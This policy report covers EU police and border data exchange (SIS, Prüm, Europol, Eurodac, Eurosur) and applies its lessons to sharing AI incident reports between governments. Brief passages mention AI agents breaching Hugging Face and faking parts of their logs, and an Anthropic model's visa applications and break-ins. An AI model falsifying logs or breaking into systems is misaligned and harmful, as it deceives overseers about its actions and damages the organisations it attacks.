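Europol's databases had a more serious shortage of entries while thousands of Europeans were travelling to fight in Syria and Iraq. *EU Member States step up information exchange*, a Leiden Security and Global Affairs article written after the Paris attacks of November 2015, cites a Europol report from March 2015. By December 2014, the Europol Information System held entries on 18 foreign fighters, all supplied by two of the EU's 28 member states.

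In January 2015 gunmen killed 12 people at the Paris newspaper Charlie Hebdo. By early March the number of foreign fighters in the system had risen to 233, from eight states.

States shared more data with a separate Europol project that analysed travelling fighters. By the end of February 2015 it had received about 620 contributions and held data on more than 3,600 people, though 60% of the contributions came from five states. Member states reportedly believed that more than 10,000 people of interest in the EU had links to foreign fighters. By that estimate, the project covered about a third at most, and the Europol Information System, which ordinary police could search, covered about 2%.

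By contrast, the share of SIENA messages concerning terrorism rose only briefly, from about 4% before the January attack to 8% for one month, and then fell back to 4%. Only 14 of the 28 states had connected a counter-terrorism unit to the network, so in the other half the people who knew most about foreign fighters could not use it directly. Europol also blamed a lack of trust.

After the attacks of November 2015, in which 130 people died, ministers again promised to share more. They had made similar promises since 2001, as Leiden Security and Global Affairs points out, and in Europol's experience the results had generally fallen short. This time Europol also got a new unit, the European Counter Terrorism Centre, which opened in January 2016. But the broader problem lasted, and in 2026 the Commission was still trying to solve it with its proposal for a new Europol law.

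### Searching

States searched SIS 17.8 billion times in 2025, or almost 49 million times a day. This was 18% more than in 2024. SIS is a successful example of international cooperation, but the number of searches is a poor measure of how much police officers use it.

Most of the searches are automatic. If a camera over a motorway reads 50,000 number plates a day and a computer checks each one, that makes 50,000 searches, even if no officer suspects any of the drivers. Software can also check everyone on a flight at once, using the airline's passenger list. eu-LISA counted about 4 billion automatic searches in 2021, 9.9 billion in 2024 and more than 12 billion in 2025.

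The Netherlands and Belgium made more than half of all searches in 2025, and nearly all of theirs were automatic:

| Country | All searches (millions) | Automatic (millions) | Manual (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5,190 | 4,943 | 247 |
| Belgium | 3,989 | 3,950 | 39 |
| France | 1,737 | 1,061 | 676 |
| Spain | 1,584 | 791 | 794 |
| Italy | 796 | 367 | 429 |
| Cyprus | 83 | 0 | 83 |

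Belgium used SIS 48 times as much as Cyprus when measured by total searches, but less than half as much when measured by manual searches. An automatic check that finds a stolen car is as useful as a manual one, but the totals mostly measure how many cameras a country has connected. Seven countries, including Germany, could not separate automatic searches from manual ones, so nobody can produce a full ranking by manual searches.

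Although searches rose, reported hits fell. In 2025 states reported 364,984 hits on other states' alerts, 8% fewer than the year before and about one for every 49,000 searches. eu-LISA does not explain the fall. The added searches may mostly check cars and people that nobody is looking for.

Fingerprint searches in SIS are better evidence of routine use. They rose by 88% in 2025, to 13.1 million. One reason is the Entry/Exit System, an EU database in which border guards register non-EU travellers and their fingerprints. According to the European Commission (2026), daily fingerprint checks in SIS rose from about 17,000 to about 87,000 after that system started. Border guards now take the fingerprints anyway, so checking them against SIS adds little work.

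Prüm searches are far fewer, but the number of matches grew for most of the 2010s. DNA matches rose from 20,686 in 2011 to 62,944 in 2020, and confirmed fingerprint matches rose from 2,568 to 9,933. Vehicle searches that found something rose from 260,000 to 4.7 million. The European Commission warns against using these figures to rank the three kinds of data by usefulness, since police use each kind differently.

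### Acting on a match

Prüm can work very well when every state involved acts. In late summer 2011, police in a north-western German city found a man stabbed to death in a flat and a fingerprint on a door frame. Nothing suggested a link to another country, but a Prüm search produced a hit in Bulgaria. The Germans asked for the details the following day, and Bulgaria sent them within three hours. The Germans immediately entered the suspect in SIS, and police in Austria arrested him a day later.

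It is unclear how typical this is, because no EU-wide figure exists for the share of Prüm matches that lead to a follow-up request or the share that help to solve a case. The UK government's *Prüm Business and Implementation Case* notes that a state that gets a match has no duty to ask for the person's details.

The figure is missing because in many states one authority records the matches, another uses them in investigations, and often only a third, such as the prosecutor's office, can judge whether they were useful. Connecting those records would have taken effort, so in 2011 most states chose to count only the matches. Even these counts are unreliable. Both states involved in a DNA match receive a notice of it, so their figures should agree, but the European Commission found discrepancies that it could not explain.

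Many matches are also false. Old or damaged samples may yield only a few of the places in the genome, called loci, that make up a full DNA profile, and two people can match at six loci by chance. The UK government's *Prüm Feasibility Report* cites experience in France and the Netherlands, where only 26% to 38% of six-locus matches were true, compared with 82% to 94% of seven-locus matches. The official totals include false matches, so the 62,944 DNA matches of 2020 overstate the number of people identified by an unknown amount.

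Officials have long known about this. In October 2013 a Council working group discussed whether to publish "filtered" statistics, limited to matches that could help an investigation, and put off the decision. The Council of the European Union's *Statistics and reports on automated data exchange for 2018* (2020) still lists the question as outstanding, and the match figures for each country have been deleted from its public copy. The Council compiles these statistics every year, but its *Statistics and reports on automated data exchange for 2024* (2025) is marked LIMITE, which restricts its circulation.

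One contributor to a Commission consultation reported using the fingerprint exchange more than 14,000 times in 2020 and receiving information relevant to an investigation in 620 cases, or about 4% of searches. Without the number of matches, we can't tell how many of them produced nothing useful. But the figure suggests that an office can find the system worth using even when only a few per cent of its searches help an investigation.

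A better method is to track what happens after each match. *The light's at the end of the funnel* does this for DNA matches between the Netherlands and nine other countries, including Germany, France and Spain. It argues that a match does nothing to solve a crime unless it is followed up, so the useful measure is how many matches play a part in an investigation. The work is laborious because Broeders and a co-author had to ask Dutch prosecutors about individual criminal cases.

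SIS has one outcome measure of this sort. In 2025, states reported about 104,000 hits on alerts for people whom another state had ordered to leave. They also confirmed 20,392 returns after finding such people leaving at an external border. In those cases, the state that had issued the order learned through SIS that the person had left, which it might otherwise never have learned. These confirmations do not show that the alerts made anyone leave.

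Prüm II will improve the statistics on follow-up, but the European Commission expects that the router's figures will not cover investigations through to their end. Information on whether a match solved a case would still depend on what states report.

### What explains the differences?

The five common explanations are legal duty, cost, fit with daily work, reciprocity and the shock of an attack, but none accounts for all four stages. Fit with daily work best explains searching, cost explains much of why connections are missing, and a legal duty gets states to start. Each explanation also predicts something different for AI incident reports. These predictions are inferred from police work, since governments have not yet exchanged enough AI reports to test them.

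#### Legal duty

The Prüm deadline had little effect by itself. Until December 2014 the EU treaties limited the Commission's power to enforce older laws on police cooperation, so states that missed the deadline risked nothing for more than three years. In September 2016 the Commission sent letters of formal notice to Croatia, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Portugal. By 2022 all five had authorisation for all three kinds of data. The timing suggests that enforcement helped, but it doesn't explain all of the progress, because some of the work had started before the letters (experts had already evaluated Greece for DNA in 2014).

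It helped with the part that is easy to check. A state can satisfy officials in Brussels by passing an evaluation, but it is much harder to find out whether its detectives benefit. Ireland has been authorised to exchange fingerprint data since 2018 but has only three partners.

A duty to exchange AI incident reports would therefore probably lead governments to name a contact office and send some reports, but it would do less to make those reports frequent or useful. The AI Act doesn't impose such a duty towards countries outside the EU, so if legal duty is what matters most, very few reports will cross the EU's borders under the present rules.

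#### Cost and technical readiness

Comparing vehicle data with DNA data comes close to an experiment, because the same states had the same deadline under the same law. For vehicle data, however, a state needed only one connection, to Eucaris, to reach every other participant. In 2020, states had 88% of the possible connections for vehicle data and 72% for DNA. By February 2026, all 27 EU states were exchanging vehicle data.

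Vehicle data might also have wider coverage because they are less sensitive than DNA data. The simpler design did not make states start sooner, since fewer were authorised to exchange vehicle data than DNA data in 2011. Lower cost seems to have mainly affected how many partners a state reached once it had started.

Personal contact also seems to make it easier for states to start exchanging data. Austrian experts helped evaluate Italy, Ireland and Norway for fingerprint exchange, and all three now exchange fingerprints with Austria, which is Norway's only fingerprint partner. Three cases don't prove much, but a state that has just tested its software with another country's experts has an obvious first partner.

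AI incident reports need no fingerprint software, so sharing them should take far less technical work. But the AI Act requires confidentiality agreements, and the legal work these involve could be a similar obstacle. If ten governments each had to sign an agreement with every other, they would need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 agreements. Experience with police data exchange suggests that they would sign with their closest partners first and that many of the other agreements would never be signed. A single agreement that new members could join would avoid this.

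#### Fit with daily work

States use a system most when using it takes no separate decision. A camera checks plates against SIS automatically, and a border guard who already has a traveller's fingerprints can check them in the same step. To report a foreign fighter, by contrast, an intelligence officer had to decide that the name belonged in a European database, and in half the member states the officer had no direct connection through which to send it.

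The EU has also created demand for one system by requiring police to search it before they use another. Police who want to identify an unknown suspect through the Entry/Exit System must first search the other states' fingerprint databases through Prüm. They can go ahead without complete results only if that search has not finished after two days.

This explanation applies less well to the other stages. More searches in SIS did not produce more hits, and there may be nobody to work on a Prüm match even when it arrives automatically.

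The European experience is discouraging for AI incident reporting, because serious AI incidents are rare compared with stolen cars. An official who handles a few reports a year will not form a habit of using an exchange, and there is no stream of routine checks to automate. If the same pattern holds, reports will cross borders when a company's report to its own regulator can also go abroad with little extra work, and will stall when someone has to write a second version for foreign readers. An exchange could also look busier than it is. Near misses and automatic notices might arrive in the thousands, but their number would be as poor a measure of cooperation as Belgium's number-plate figures.

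#### Reciprocity

Exchange through these systems is less balanced than it would be if states shared only in return for equal value. Belgium answers fingerprint searches from 13 countries without sending ordinary searches back. States also agree on daily limits for fingerprint searches to avoid overloading one another, and the Council of the European Union records some very unequal limits. For comparing full sets of prints, Germany and Latvia have a limit of 60 a day in one direction and four in the other. In the foreign fighter project, five states supplied most of the material while others supplied little.

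Reciprocity still matters. A state that stays out of Prüm can't search its neighbours' data, so the system requires a minimum exchange, though not an equal one. EU members also deal with one another on many other subjects, so a state that gives more fingerprints than it gets may gain elsewhere.

With AI, the imbalance would be larger and last longer, because most of the important reports would come from American companies. Under strict reciprocity, the United States would share little unless its partners offered test results or something else it wanted. Europe's experience with police data exchange gives some reason to expect more sharing than that, at least between governments that need one another for other reasons.

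#### The shock of an attack

The clearest evidence comes from the month after the Charlie Hebdo attack, when the share of SIENA messages about terrorism doubled. It then returned to its earlier level. A share can fall because other messages increase, so the drop doesn't prove that states sent fewer warnings, but the article gives no sign of a lasting change in how they used SIENA. The number of foreign fighters in the Europol Information System did rise in the same months, from 18 to 233, and entries stay in a database after attention to terrorism falls.

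So a shock may have the most lasting effect if governments use it to build something. Belgium's two-way fingerprint exchange with 20 states for terrorism cases may have resulted from the 2016 Brussels attacks, though the Council's table does not include Belgium's reason for making the exception.

The Hugging Face breach and the disclosures that followed were a similar shock for AI in the summer of 2026. If the pattern holds, governments will have shared more information than usual with one another in the following weeks, and the exchanges will decline unless someone makes them routine, with staff and a secure channel. This would be easy to test if someone recorded how many reports governments exchange in each month of 2027.

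## How good is the data that states enter?

Most of the data in Europe's police and border systems seems good enough to act on, but states leave out details, send some entries late and don't always count events the same way. A bad entry mostly causes trouble for officers in other countries, so the state that made it has little reason to correct it.

The European Court of Auditors' *EU information systems supporting border control* (2019) provides the most detailed evidence. The auditors examined SIS, the Visa Information System, Eurodac (a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints), Eurosur and the national systems for passenger name records. They visited border posts and interviewed officials in Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland, and they received 951 replies to a survey of border guards in 32 countries. More than half of the guards who replied said they had at some point been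 unable to consult the data when deciding whether to let someone in. One likely reason is poor connections, for instance on ships and moving trains.

Five countries are a small sample, but the auditors' figures on quality warnings and late fingerprints come from the central systems and cover all the states.

### Wrong names and empty fields

Since April 2017, eu-LISA has run an automatic monthly check on SIS. The software flags possible errors, such as a name badly converted from another alphabet or the word "UNKNOWN" typed by an officer to get past a control. At the time of the audit, the check produced about 3 million warnings a month on an average of 82 million records, or one for every 27 records. The number of warnings was not falling significantly.

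The Commission objected that a warning marks only a possible error. An alert stays on the list for as long as it exists, even if a state checks it and finds it correct. If most of the warnings were false alarms, the total would have stayed near 3 million even after states had checked every one.

Nobody at EU level could find out whether that was so. Data protection rules let eu-LISA see only the totals for each country and type of alert, so it couldn't tell a new warning from one that a state had ignored for a year. Neither eu-LISA nor the Commission could force a state to correct an entry. The 3 million warnings are therefore better evidence of weak supervision than of the number of mistakes in the data.

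The auditors also found first names in the surname field and missing or incomplete dates of birth. A guard who searches for a name may then get hundreds of results, mostly for other people, and has to check them by hand. This slows the border check and makes it easier to overlook the right result. The Commission replied that an alert is complete if it contains the legal minimum, and that a state presumably leaves out optional details because it doesn't have them. This reasonably explains missing birth dates, but not first names in the surname field.

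Errors in SIS also spread to other systems. Many states compare airline passenger lists with SIS, and an alert with too few details flags innocent passengers, each of whom an officer has to clear. Earlier evaluations found that the French and Polish national copies of SIS did not fully match the central database. An officer in Warsaw could therefore have missed an alert that an officer in Copenhagen would have found, because officers in Copenhagen search the central database directly.

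The model's name is the field in an AI incident report most like a surname. Developers often test a model under a working name before they release it, and they may update it later without changing its public name. If a British evaluator reported a dangerous capability under the working name, an Australian official searching for the public name would not find the report. Making the field compulsory would not solve this. Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it published its disclosure, so its only honest entry would have been "unknown".

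### What states and the EU have repaired since

Some fixes were under way before the auditors finished. A 2018 law made eu-LISA responsible for automatic quality checks and for reporting the results. The auditors recommended monthly statistics on how many errors each state had corrected, with a target date of the end of 2020, and the Commission accepted.

The 2018 rules on SIS itself took effect on 7 March 2023, about a year late, according to eu-LISA's *SIS technical report 2023 2024*. They allow states to add palm prints, facial images, DNA records and prints from crime scenes to alerts, and to search with those prints. Fingerprint searches are probably the most useful fix for wrong names, because they can identify someone whatever name an officer has typed. Only ten states said they were ready for these searches when SIS first offered them, though they are now routine. But they can find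 only alerts that contain fingerprints. SIS also stored facial images, but these were not yet used to identify anyone.

Work on the checks has gone more slowly. eu-LISA planned technical improvements to its data consistency checks for 2023 or 2024 but postponed them to the end of 2025. It expects to connect SIS to a central repository for statistics in the second quarter of 2027. The European Commission's 2024 report on linking the EU's databases lists quality controls as part of the new architecture, so supervision should improve once states and eu-LISA have finished connecting the databases.

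Inspections are another way to get errors corrected, but they are slow too. Under the programme that the European Court of Auditors examined, a team of experts visited each Schengen country once every five years. After the team found a fault, almost two years could pass before the country had to start reporting what it had done about it. Four years after its visit, France had carried out 87% of the recommendations it was given. Two years after their visits, Poland had carried out 79% and Italy was still working on 15%. The Commission can send a team back. In theory, the Council can also recommend border checks between a country with serious and persistent failings and its neighbours, but that is far too drastic a way to deal with data errors such as misspelt names.

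A later audit examined the security of SIS rather than the accuracy of its data. In 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, found thousands of cybersecurity flaws that it rated highly severe. The contractor took between eight months and more than five years to fix them, according to Agence Europe's *Schengen Information System*, which relays a Bloomberg report. This suggests that repairs can take years even when an auditor can see the faults and one company is responsible for them.

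### What counts as one incident?

Eurosur has a more basic problem because states disagree about what to count. If a boat lands with 30 people who have no right to enter, some states would file 30 reports and others would file one for the whole group. The European Court of Auditors concluded that the number of incidents therefore did not show the true scale of events at the borders.

States recorded more than 140,000 incidents in Eurosur between 2013 and 2017. Hungary recorded over 25,000 of them, while Germany, France and 12 other countries recorded fewer than 5,000 each. Hungary lay on a main migration route in 2015, so some of the difference must be real, but it's unclear from the totals how much. This made it harder for Frontex, the EU's border agency, to decide where to send more staff and equipment. States also reported in different formats, which made their reports hard to combine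 and sometimes impossible for other states to use. The Commission replied that a new law, due by the end of 2019, would let it standardise the format and timing of reports.

AI incidents would be at least as hard to count. Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications, which one government could record as 20 near misses and another as one. A government that counted each agent in the attack on Hugging Face as a separate incident would record about 700. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins together, so a regulator that counts announcements would record one incident, while a regulator that counts victims would record three.

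The opposite error is also possible, because several organisations may report the same event. The victim, OpenAI and the OECD's monitor each published a record of the Hugging Face breach. A foreign government that received all three could take them for more than one incident, especially as the victim's record did not name a model. If governments compared their yearly totals without agreeing on what counts as one incident, they would partly be comparing differences in how they file reports, as happened with Eurosur.

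Severity labels would cause similar confusion, as the conflicting classifications of the Hugging Face breach show. A foreign official who saw only that the breach fell below California's reporting threshold might conclude that little had happened. The official would need to know what the agents did and what damage followed, in terms that don't depend on any one country's law.

### Late fingerprints and late corrections

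Eurodac does have a deadline, but states have often missed it. Under the EU rules in force when the European Court of Auditors did its audit, the country where an asylum seeker first entered the Union was normally responsible for the claim. To prove which country that was, states had to take people's fingerprints and send them to Eurodac within 72 hours. The Court found that at least one state had sent its data late every year since Eurodac began in 2003. In 2017 the average time exceeded the limit in 15 countries. Spain took 30 days on average, ten times the limit.

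Someone could therefore enter Spain, travel to Germany and apply for asylum there before the fingerprints taken in Spain reached the database. German officials would find no match, and Germany would have to handle the claim instead of Spain. A state that benefits from such delays has little incentive to send fingerprints sooner, though the auditors did not accuse Spain of delaying on purpose.

The law also allowed longer delays in some circumstances, and the statistics did not separate these from violations. SIS and Eurosur had no comparable time limits. Some states entered events in Eurosur in real time, while others did so once a week, so the arrival of a large group could take a week to appear in a system designed for live information. The Eurodac deadline let auditors measure how late states were, even though it did not make them punctual.

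A new version of Eurodac, which also stores facial images, started in June 2026. States are joining it gradually, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*, so it is too early to judge whether they have become faster.

The deadlines in AI laws mostly apply to companies reporting to their own regulators. Without a deadline for sending reports abroad, a report could reach Sacramento within 15 days and then wait there for months. The police evidence suggests that such a deadline would help only if someone measured and published the delays.

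AI incident reports also change more than fingerprints do. A government that received only Hugging Face's first disclosure would not know whose agents were responsible. One that received only the July reports would not know that the agents had faked parts of their logs. Either file would be out of date, like a national copy of SIS that no longer matches the original.

Speed and accuracy also conflict. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach late because it wanted to finish investigating first. A short deadline produces reports with more gaps and mistakes. That is acceptable if corrections reach everyone who received the first version. Otherwise, the mistakes stay in other countries' files.

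### Matches that happen by chance

Data can mislead even when every entry is correct. The chance matches that inflate the Prüm totals become more common as states compare more DNA profiles. Tully and Pope (2014), in *Statistical Study*, a report for the UK government, estimate the number of such matches with a simple formula:

Expected chance matches = profiles in database 1 × profiles in database 2 × probability that two unrelated profiles match

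Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state compares 100,000 profiles with a database of 1,000,000, which makes 100 billion comparisons. If two unrelated profiles have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, the search will produce about 100 false matches even if no laboratory makes a mistake. If the laboratories test two more loci, each of which cuts that chance tenfold, it falls to one in 100 billion, and the search will produce only about one false match.

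Extra loci have about this much effect in real databases. Tully and Pope estimated how many chance matches the UK would get if it compared its unsolved crime-scene profiles with the databases of 12 other countries. The middle column totals their estimates, and the last column gives the French and Dutch shares of true matches for comparison.

| Matching loci | Expected chance matches for the UK | Share of matches that were true |
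|---|---|---|
| 6 | 873 | 26–38% |
| 7 | 81 | 82–94% |
| 8 | 4 | About 98% or more |

They also tested the method on countries that had already exchanged data. It predicted 259 chance matches between French crime-scene profiles and the German database, and the actual number was 211. For France and the Netherlands, it predicted 57, and there were 51. Both predictions were a little high but of the right order of magnitude.

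The size of the databases matters as much as the number of loci. The UK has many more profiles of known people than of unsolved crimes. If it compared all of those people's profiles with the German database, the estimated number of chance matches would rise from about 210 to about 6,600. Forensic scientists argued in *Expansion of the European Standard Set* that the seven loci then standard in Europe would not be enough for mass exchanges, and the standard set now has twelve. Belgian research summarised by BELSPO, the country's federal science policy office, also found that authorities need to review their thresholds as databases grow.

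A stricter threshold would miss the roughly one-third of six-locus matches that were real, some of which may have involved murders. Tully and Pope therefore suggested that the UK follow up the weaker matches only for the most serious crimes, and normally require ten matching loci before giving another country a person's details.

A rule meant to catch errors produced many false matches. The Prüm software accepts a single difference between two profiles, because a typing error in a laboratory could otherwise hide a real match. By July 2011 the Netherlands had 10,138 matches with other countries, and in 3,676 of them six loci matched and one didn't. Van der Beek (2011), the custodian of the Dutch DNA database, reported in *Forensic DNA Profiles Crossing Borders in Europe* that only one of the 3,676 had proved to be real. The Dutch may have missed a few others, because they normally ignored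 these matches except in more serious cases, but statistical calculations suggested that the large number was due to chance. The Netherlands could not exclude six-locus matches from the results, because the rules were fixed until every EU state had joined.

The EU has now tightened part of this. The European Commission's *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1064 de la Comisión* (2026), which sets the technical rules for the Prüm II router, requires a new profile of a known person to have at least ten complete loci before a state can send it for comparison. A profile from a crime scene still needs only six, and six identical loci still count as an exact match, but if one value clearly differs, at least eight other loci must now match. This should remove many of the matches that the Dutch were ignoring in 2011, but only once the router starts in 2027. The new minimum also does not apply to the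 first full comparison of old profiles, so states should expect many chance matches when they connect.

The same calculation applies, on a smaller scale, to governments that use software to link AI incident reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one regulator has 600 reports and another has 1,000, and that the software links any two that name the same developer, month and type of failure. If there are five developers, twelve months and ten types of failure, all equally common, two unrelated reports will agree on all three once in 5 × 12 × 10 = 600 comparisons. The two regulators have 600,000 pairs to compare, so they would get about 1,000 false links. Recording the exact day instead of the month would cut this to about 33. Real reports would cluster around a few companies and a few months, which would make false links more common.

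### How much would the OECD's reporting framework help?

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident. Countries could all adopt these criteria and still adapt their response to their own policies and laws. Matias and Zhang's complaint that no standards exist for describing AI incidents is still fair in practice, because the OECD's criteria will not be a standard until governments use them.

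The framework should help most with incompatible formats. If regulators in Brussels and Sacramento answer the same questions, someone in Canberra can compare their reports. The framework could also reduce false links, since reports with more detail in shared fields are easier to tell apart.

But Eurosur shows that a common form does not guarantee consistent data. Its users all had the same interface, yet they disagreed about whether 30 people in a boat counted as one incident or 30. Finland shared both the compulsory and the optional information, while France and Poland entered only what was compulsory. Countries that adapt the OECD's framework to their own laws could easily diverge in the same way, with one treating a field as essential and another leaving it blank.

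Duplicates are a separate problem, because 29 answers about an event aren't enough to show that another report describes the same event. Hugging Face and OpenAI could both have filled in a form correctly in July and still have given different answers about which model was involved. To link the two reports reliably, someone would have to issue a reference number for both to use, and later corrections would need it too. A shared severity scale would help only if governments used it alongside or instead of the thresholds in their own laws.

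No list of criteria can make a government send reports on time or correct them. SIS has legally compulsory fields, and officers still put first names where surnames belong. The OECD has even less power over its members' entries than eu-LISA.

As long as serious AI incidents remain rare, though, an official who receives a few dozen reports a year could read every one and call the sender about a date that looks wrong. Nobody could do that for the 82 million records in SIS.

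## Why do agencies hold information back, and what changes that?

Police agencies hold information back mostly because sharing takes time and officers don't know who could use what they have. Agencies are also afraid to share because they can't fully control what happens to information once they send it abroad. Officers share more when they know the person receiving the information and get something useful in return.

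Most of the evidence comes from asking the police. *Evaluation of the implementation of the Europol Council Decision* (Disley, Irving and colleagues, 2012), written for Europol's Management Board, draws on about 60 interviews with 103 people, focus groups with 24 heads of Europol's national units (the offices that link it to each state's police) and 256 replies to a web survey. *Study on the status of information exchange amongst law enforcement authorities* (Saloven, Grant and colleagues, 2010), written for the European Commission, draws on a questionnaire sent to all 27 EU states, which 26 answered, and visits to 12 states.

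Two later studies concentrate on trust. In *Europol's Crime Analysis System*, James and Safjański (2018) argue from their own experience and earlier research, without a new sample. Neumueller's doctoral thesis (2025), *How do Structural, Cultural, and Trust-Related Factors Influence the Effectiveness of Police*, analyses 26 interviews from 2021 and 2022 with liaison officers, whom a country posts abroad to deal with the host country's police, and staff who support them at home. The interviewees belonged to two networks, one run by Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg and the other by the five Nordic countries.

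These studies are all based on what people say about sharing, and nobody watched officers decide what to send. Most of Disley and colleagues' interviewees worked in or with Europol. Neumueller, a former liaison officer, relied on volunteers whom the networks' own offices had approached. The studies are good evidence of which reasons exist, but we can't reliably judge from them how much each one matters.

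### Why officers don't share

#### Habit and ignorance

Disley and colleagues most often heard that agencies share little because they lack knowledge, time and awareness. One interviewee said the low level of sharing was "not a conspiracy". A member of Europol's board had asked 120 investigators what Europol could do for their operations, and only three or four seemed to know.

Sharing also meant extra work, because officers already had many national databases to fill in and had to enter the same suspect again for Europol. Thirteen states had software that copied the data automatically. In others, sharing depended on individual officers, and the national unit was often too weak to change their habits. A Europol director complained that junior officers ran many of these units and couldn't persuade police forces to share.

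Disley and colleagues present these reasons as hypotheses and did not test them. It is also easier to tell an evaluator "I didn't have time" than "I don't trust them". But the explanation fits the finding that states use SIS most when a search requires no separate decision.

AI regulators will probably have the same problem. OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare breach to a general public inbox, which suggests that it didn't know whom to tell or hadn't tried hard to find out. If governments are no better prepared, an up-to-date list of names and phone numbers may improve sharing more than a new treaty would.

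#### Fear of leaks

Some officers believed that Europol would pass anything they sent to all 27 member states. They preferred to deal with one country at a time because they could then control who saw the information. A handling code can ease this concern, but only if the sender expects the recipients to obey it.

Saloven and colleagues call trust the most important factor in cross-border exchange, and corruption, or the fear of it, the greatest threat to that trust. Yet almost all the states that answered their questionnaire said they trusted the others. They may have been polite because they were writing to the European Commission about their neighbours. They were more critical of agencies at home. In some countries, distrust between national agencies held up international exchange, and one agency refused to send information to international organisations because a rival agency at home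 would then be able to see it.

This could happen with AI incident reports too. An AI safety office that depends on companies' candour might not share a report with a foreign partner if it expected prosecutors in either country to get hold of it.

#### Fear of misuse

Agencies may hold information back because a recipient could use it to do harm, even while keeping it secret. Some of the Benelux officers whom Neumueller interviewed hesitated to share information with a host country if it could lead to a death sentence or another human rights abuse. Officers in both networks were more cautious with countries such as Russia, China and Iran than with EU or other Western partners.

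Police agencies sort their contacts into roughly three groups. Officers in their own network can get everything they need for a case, including sensitive details. Officers from trusted countries get general information and some case details. Everyone else gets general knowledge, such as crime trends and good practice.

For AI, the fear of misuse seems most relevant to evaluation findings, since a recipient could use a detailed finding to attack someone else. Governments will therefore probably sort their partners in a similar way, and giving every member equal access would not suit the most sensitive findings.

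#### Getting nothing back

Liaison officers mostly pass on requests from their home country. Benelux officers estimated that about 80% of the requests they handled came from home and about 20% from the host country. Nordic officers put the share from home at 60% to 90%. The officers know that this imbalance strains the relationship with the host country, and they try to compensate by offering training courses, study visits and help in applying for EU funds in return.

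The exchange doesn't always work. One officer said that when he sent his host country five questions, he got an answer to one and no explanation for the other four. He had to ask again, and might then get one more answer.

Senders may also see no result from their tips, and an analyst who repeatedly hears nothing back has little reason to send the next one quickly. Europol once told a member state about an illegal print shop producing counterfeits. The case was not a priority there, and nobody worked on it until Europol formally requested an investigation. The police then dismantled the shop.

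#### Losing the case or the credit

These studies contain little evidence that police withhold information because of rivalry over cases, although people who write about police often mention it. Disley and colleagues do not include it in their list of reasons. The closest evidence is a liaison officer's remark that his country's drug squad used to keep information to itself, but he didn't say why. James and Safjański cite earlier work on agencies that withhold information to protect their own position, then give the excuse that they didn't know what their partners needed. This is plausible, but a detective who wants the credit for an arrest is unlikely to admit it in an interview, so the evidence can't show whether the motive is rare or hidden.

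### What liaison officers add, and what they cost

A database search can show an officer that a match exists, but a liaison officer can find out whether the match matters, who is working on the case and whether a formal request is likely to succeed. James and Safjański illustrate this with an invented case. Spanish police hear of an amphetamine factory in Poland and tell their liaison officer at Europol, who speaks directly to her Polish colleague. Polish police watch the factory and see British and French vehicles, so the two officers bring in their British and French colleagues. The British officer finds that investigators in Britain are interested in the vehicles. The four countries have now found a common case, although at the start none of them knew that all four were involved.

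Working close together helps officers share information. About 130 liaison officers were based at Europol when Disley and colleagues did their study, and one described a human trafficking case that the network had solved within two to three hours. Neighbouring countries also run joint police and customs centres near their borders, where officers search their own national databases for the colleague at the next desk. Saloven and colleagues found that staff at one French-Italian centre could consult 65 databases between them and answered about 80% of foreign requests within four hours.

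Small countries can share liaison officers. Luxembourg and Iceland post none of their own but can give tasks to their partners' officers. The Benelux network had 46 of these officers and the Nordic network had 32. This works well for ordinary requests, but investigators prefer an officer from their own country for complex or sensitive ones, even though these networks are decades old. Two or three governments without frontier developers could share an AI liaison officer in Washington, but they should expect their partners to hold back the most delicate questions.

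The main drawback of this way of working is that it leaves few records. James and Safjański report that national units routinely exchanged information with their own liaison officers at Europol's headquarters, but that little of it entered Europol's records. Europol's analysts could not compare the unrecorded information with reports from other countries, and nobody could later check whether it was true. Saloven and colleagues found that even the central offices that handle foreign requests didn't always know what other units in their country had sent abroad.

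Information shared informally also has limited legal use. An officer can phone a colleague to find out what exists, but needs a formal request before using the answer in court. Informal sharing also gives the public less protection. If two officers exchange a false suspicion about someone by phone, an inspector will struggle to find out who passed it on, and the person may never learn why the police keep stopping him.

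Agencies can also lose knowledge when an officer posted abroad goes home. Neither the Nordic nor the Benelux network has a proper plan for returning officers. One Nordic officer expected to end up wherever there was "an empty office", and a Benelux officer said that a posting abroad was bad for an officer's career. A government that wants good people to do this work needs to give them a good reason to return.

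The two networks try to balance speed and record-keeping differently. Benelux requests normally go through a national contact point, which checks that they are lawful, knows what others have already asked and can sometimes answer a repeated question itself. The extra step is a nuisance in urgent cases. One Nordic country lets its police phone any liaison officer in the network directly. Neumueller suggests that a future EU network should use a contact point for ordinary requests and allow direct calls in urgent cases, to be logged afterwards.

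That compromise would suit AI incidents. If agents are attacking a hospital in another country, an official should phone the authorities there. But a call between British and American officials leaves Australia uninformed, and analysts can't find patterns across calls if no one records them.

### Two British breaches of trust

Britain twice gave its European partners reason to distrust it, once as a recipient of data and once as a sender. Both times, the public learned what had happened from journalists who had seen internal documents.

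Britain joined SIS in 2015. In 2018 EUobserver, a Brussels news site, reported that a confidential EU document described unlawful full and partial copies of the database in Britain, some of them out of date. National copies are normal in SIS, but an outdated one could lead an officer to stop someone whose alert another country had already deleted. Extra copies also make it harder for the countries that supplied the data to know who can see it.

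The consequences were mild. In 2019 the European Commission said that Britain had taken steps to fix the problems and that other states had difficulties too. Britain kept its access until the end of 2020, then lost it because of Brexit, not the copies.

The other case concerned criminal records. An EU state that convicts a citizen of another member state has to notify that person's home country. In January 2020 The Guardian reported that Britain had failed to send about 75,000 of these notices, roughly one in three, because of a computer error that went unnoticed for five years. Without the notice, the home country may not know about the conviction when its citizen returns and applies to work with children, or appears in court again.

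According to the newspaper, minutes from the UK's criminal records office showed that the Home Office was nervous about sending the old notices because doing so could damage Britain's reputation. The failure therefore began as a mistake, and officials concealed it once they found it. Here too, Britain's partners did not end the exchange. The December 2020 agreement between the EU and Britain provides for continued sharing of criminal records, DNA and fingerprints.

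A regulator that discovers a backlog of unsent AI incident reports would face the same temptation to hide it, and the backlog becomes more embarrassing the longer the regulator waits. Partners can make disclosure easier by treating a late report much more leniently if the sender volunteers it than if a journalist uncovers it.

### When does concealment pay?

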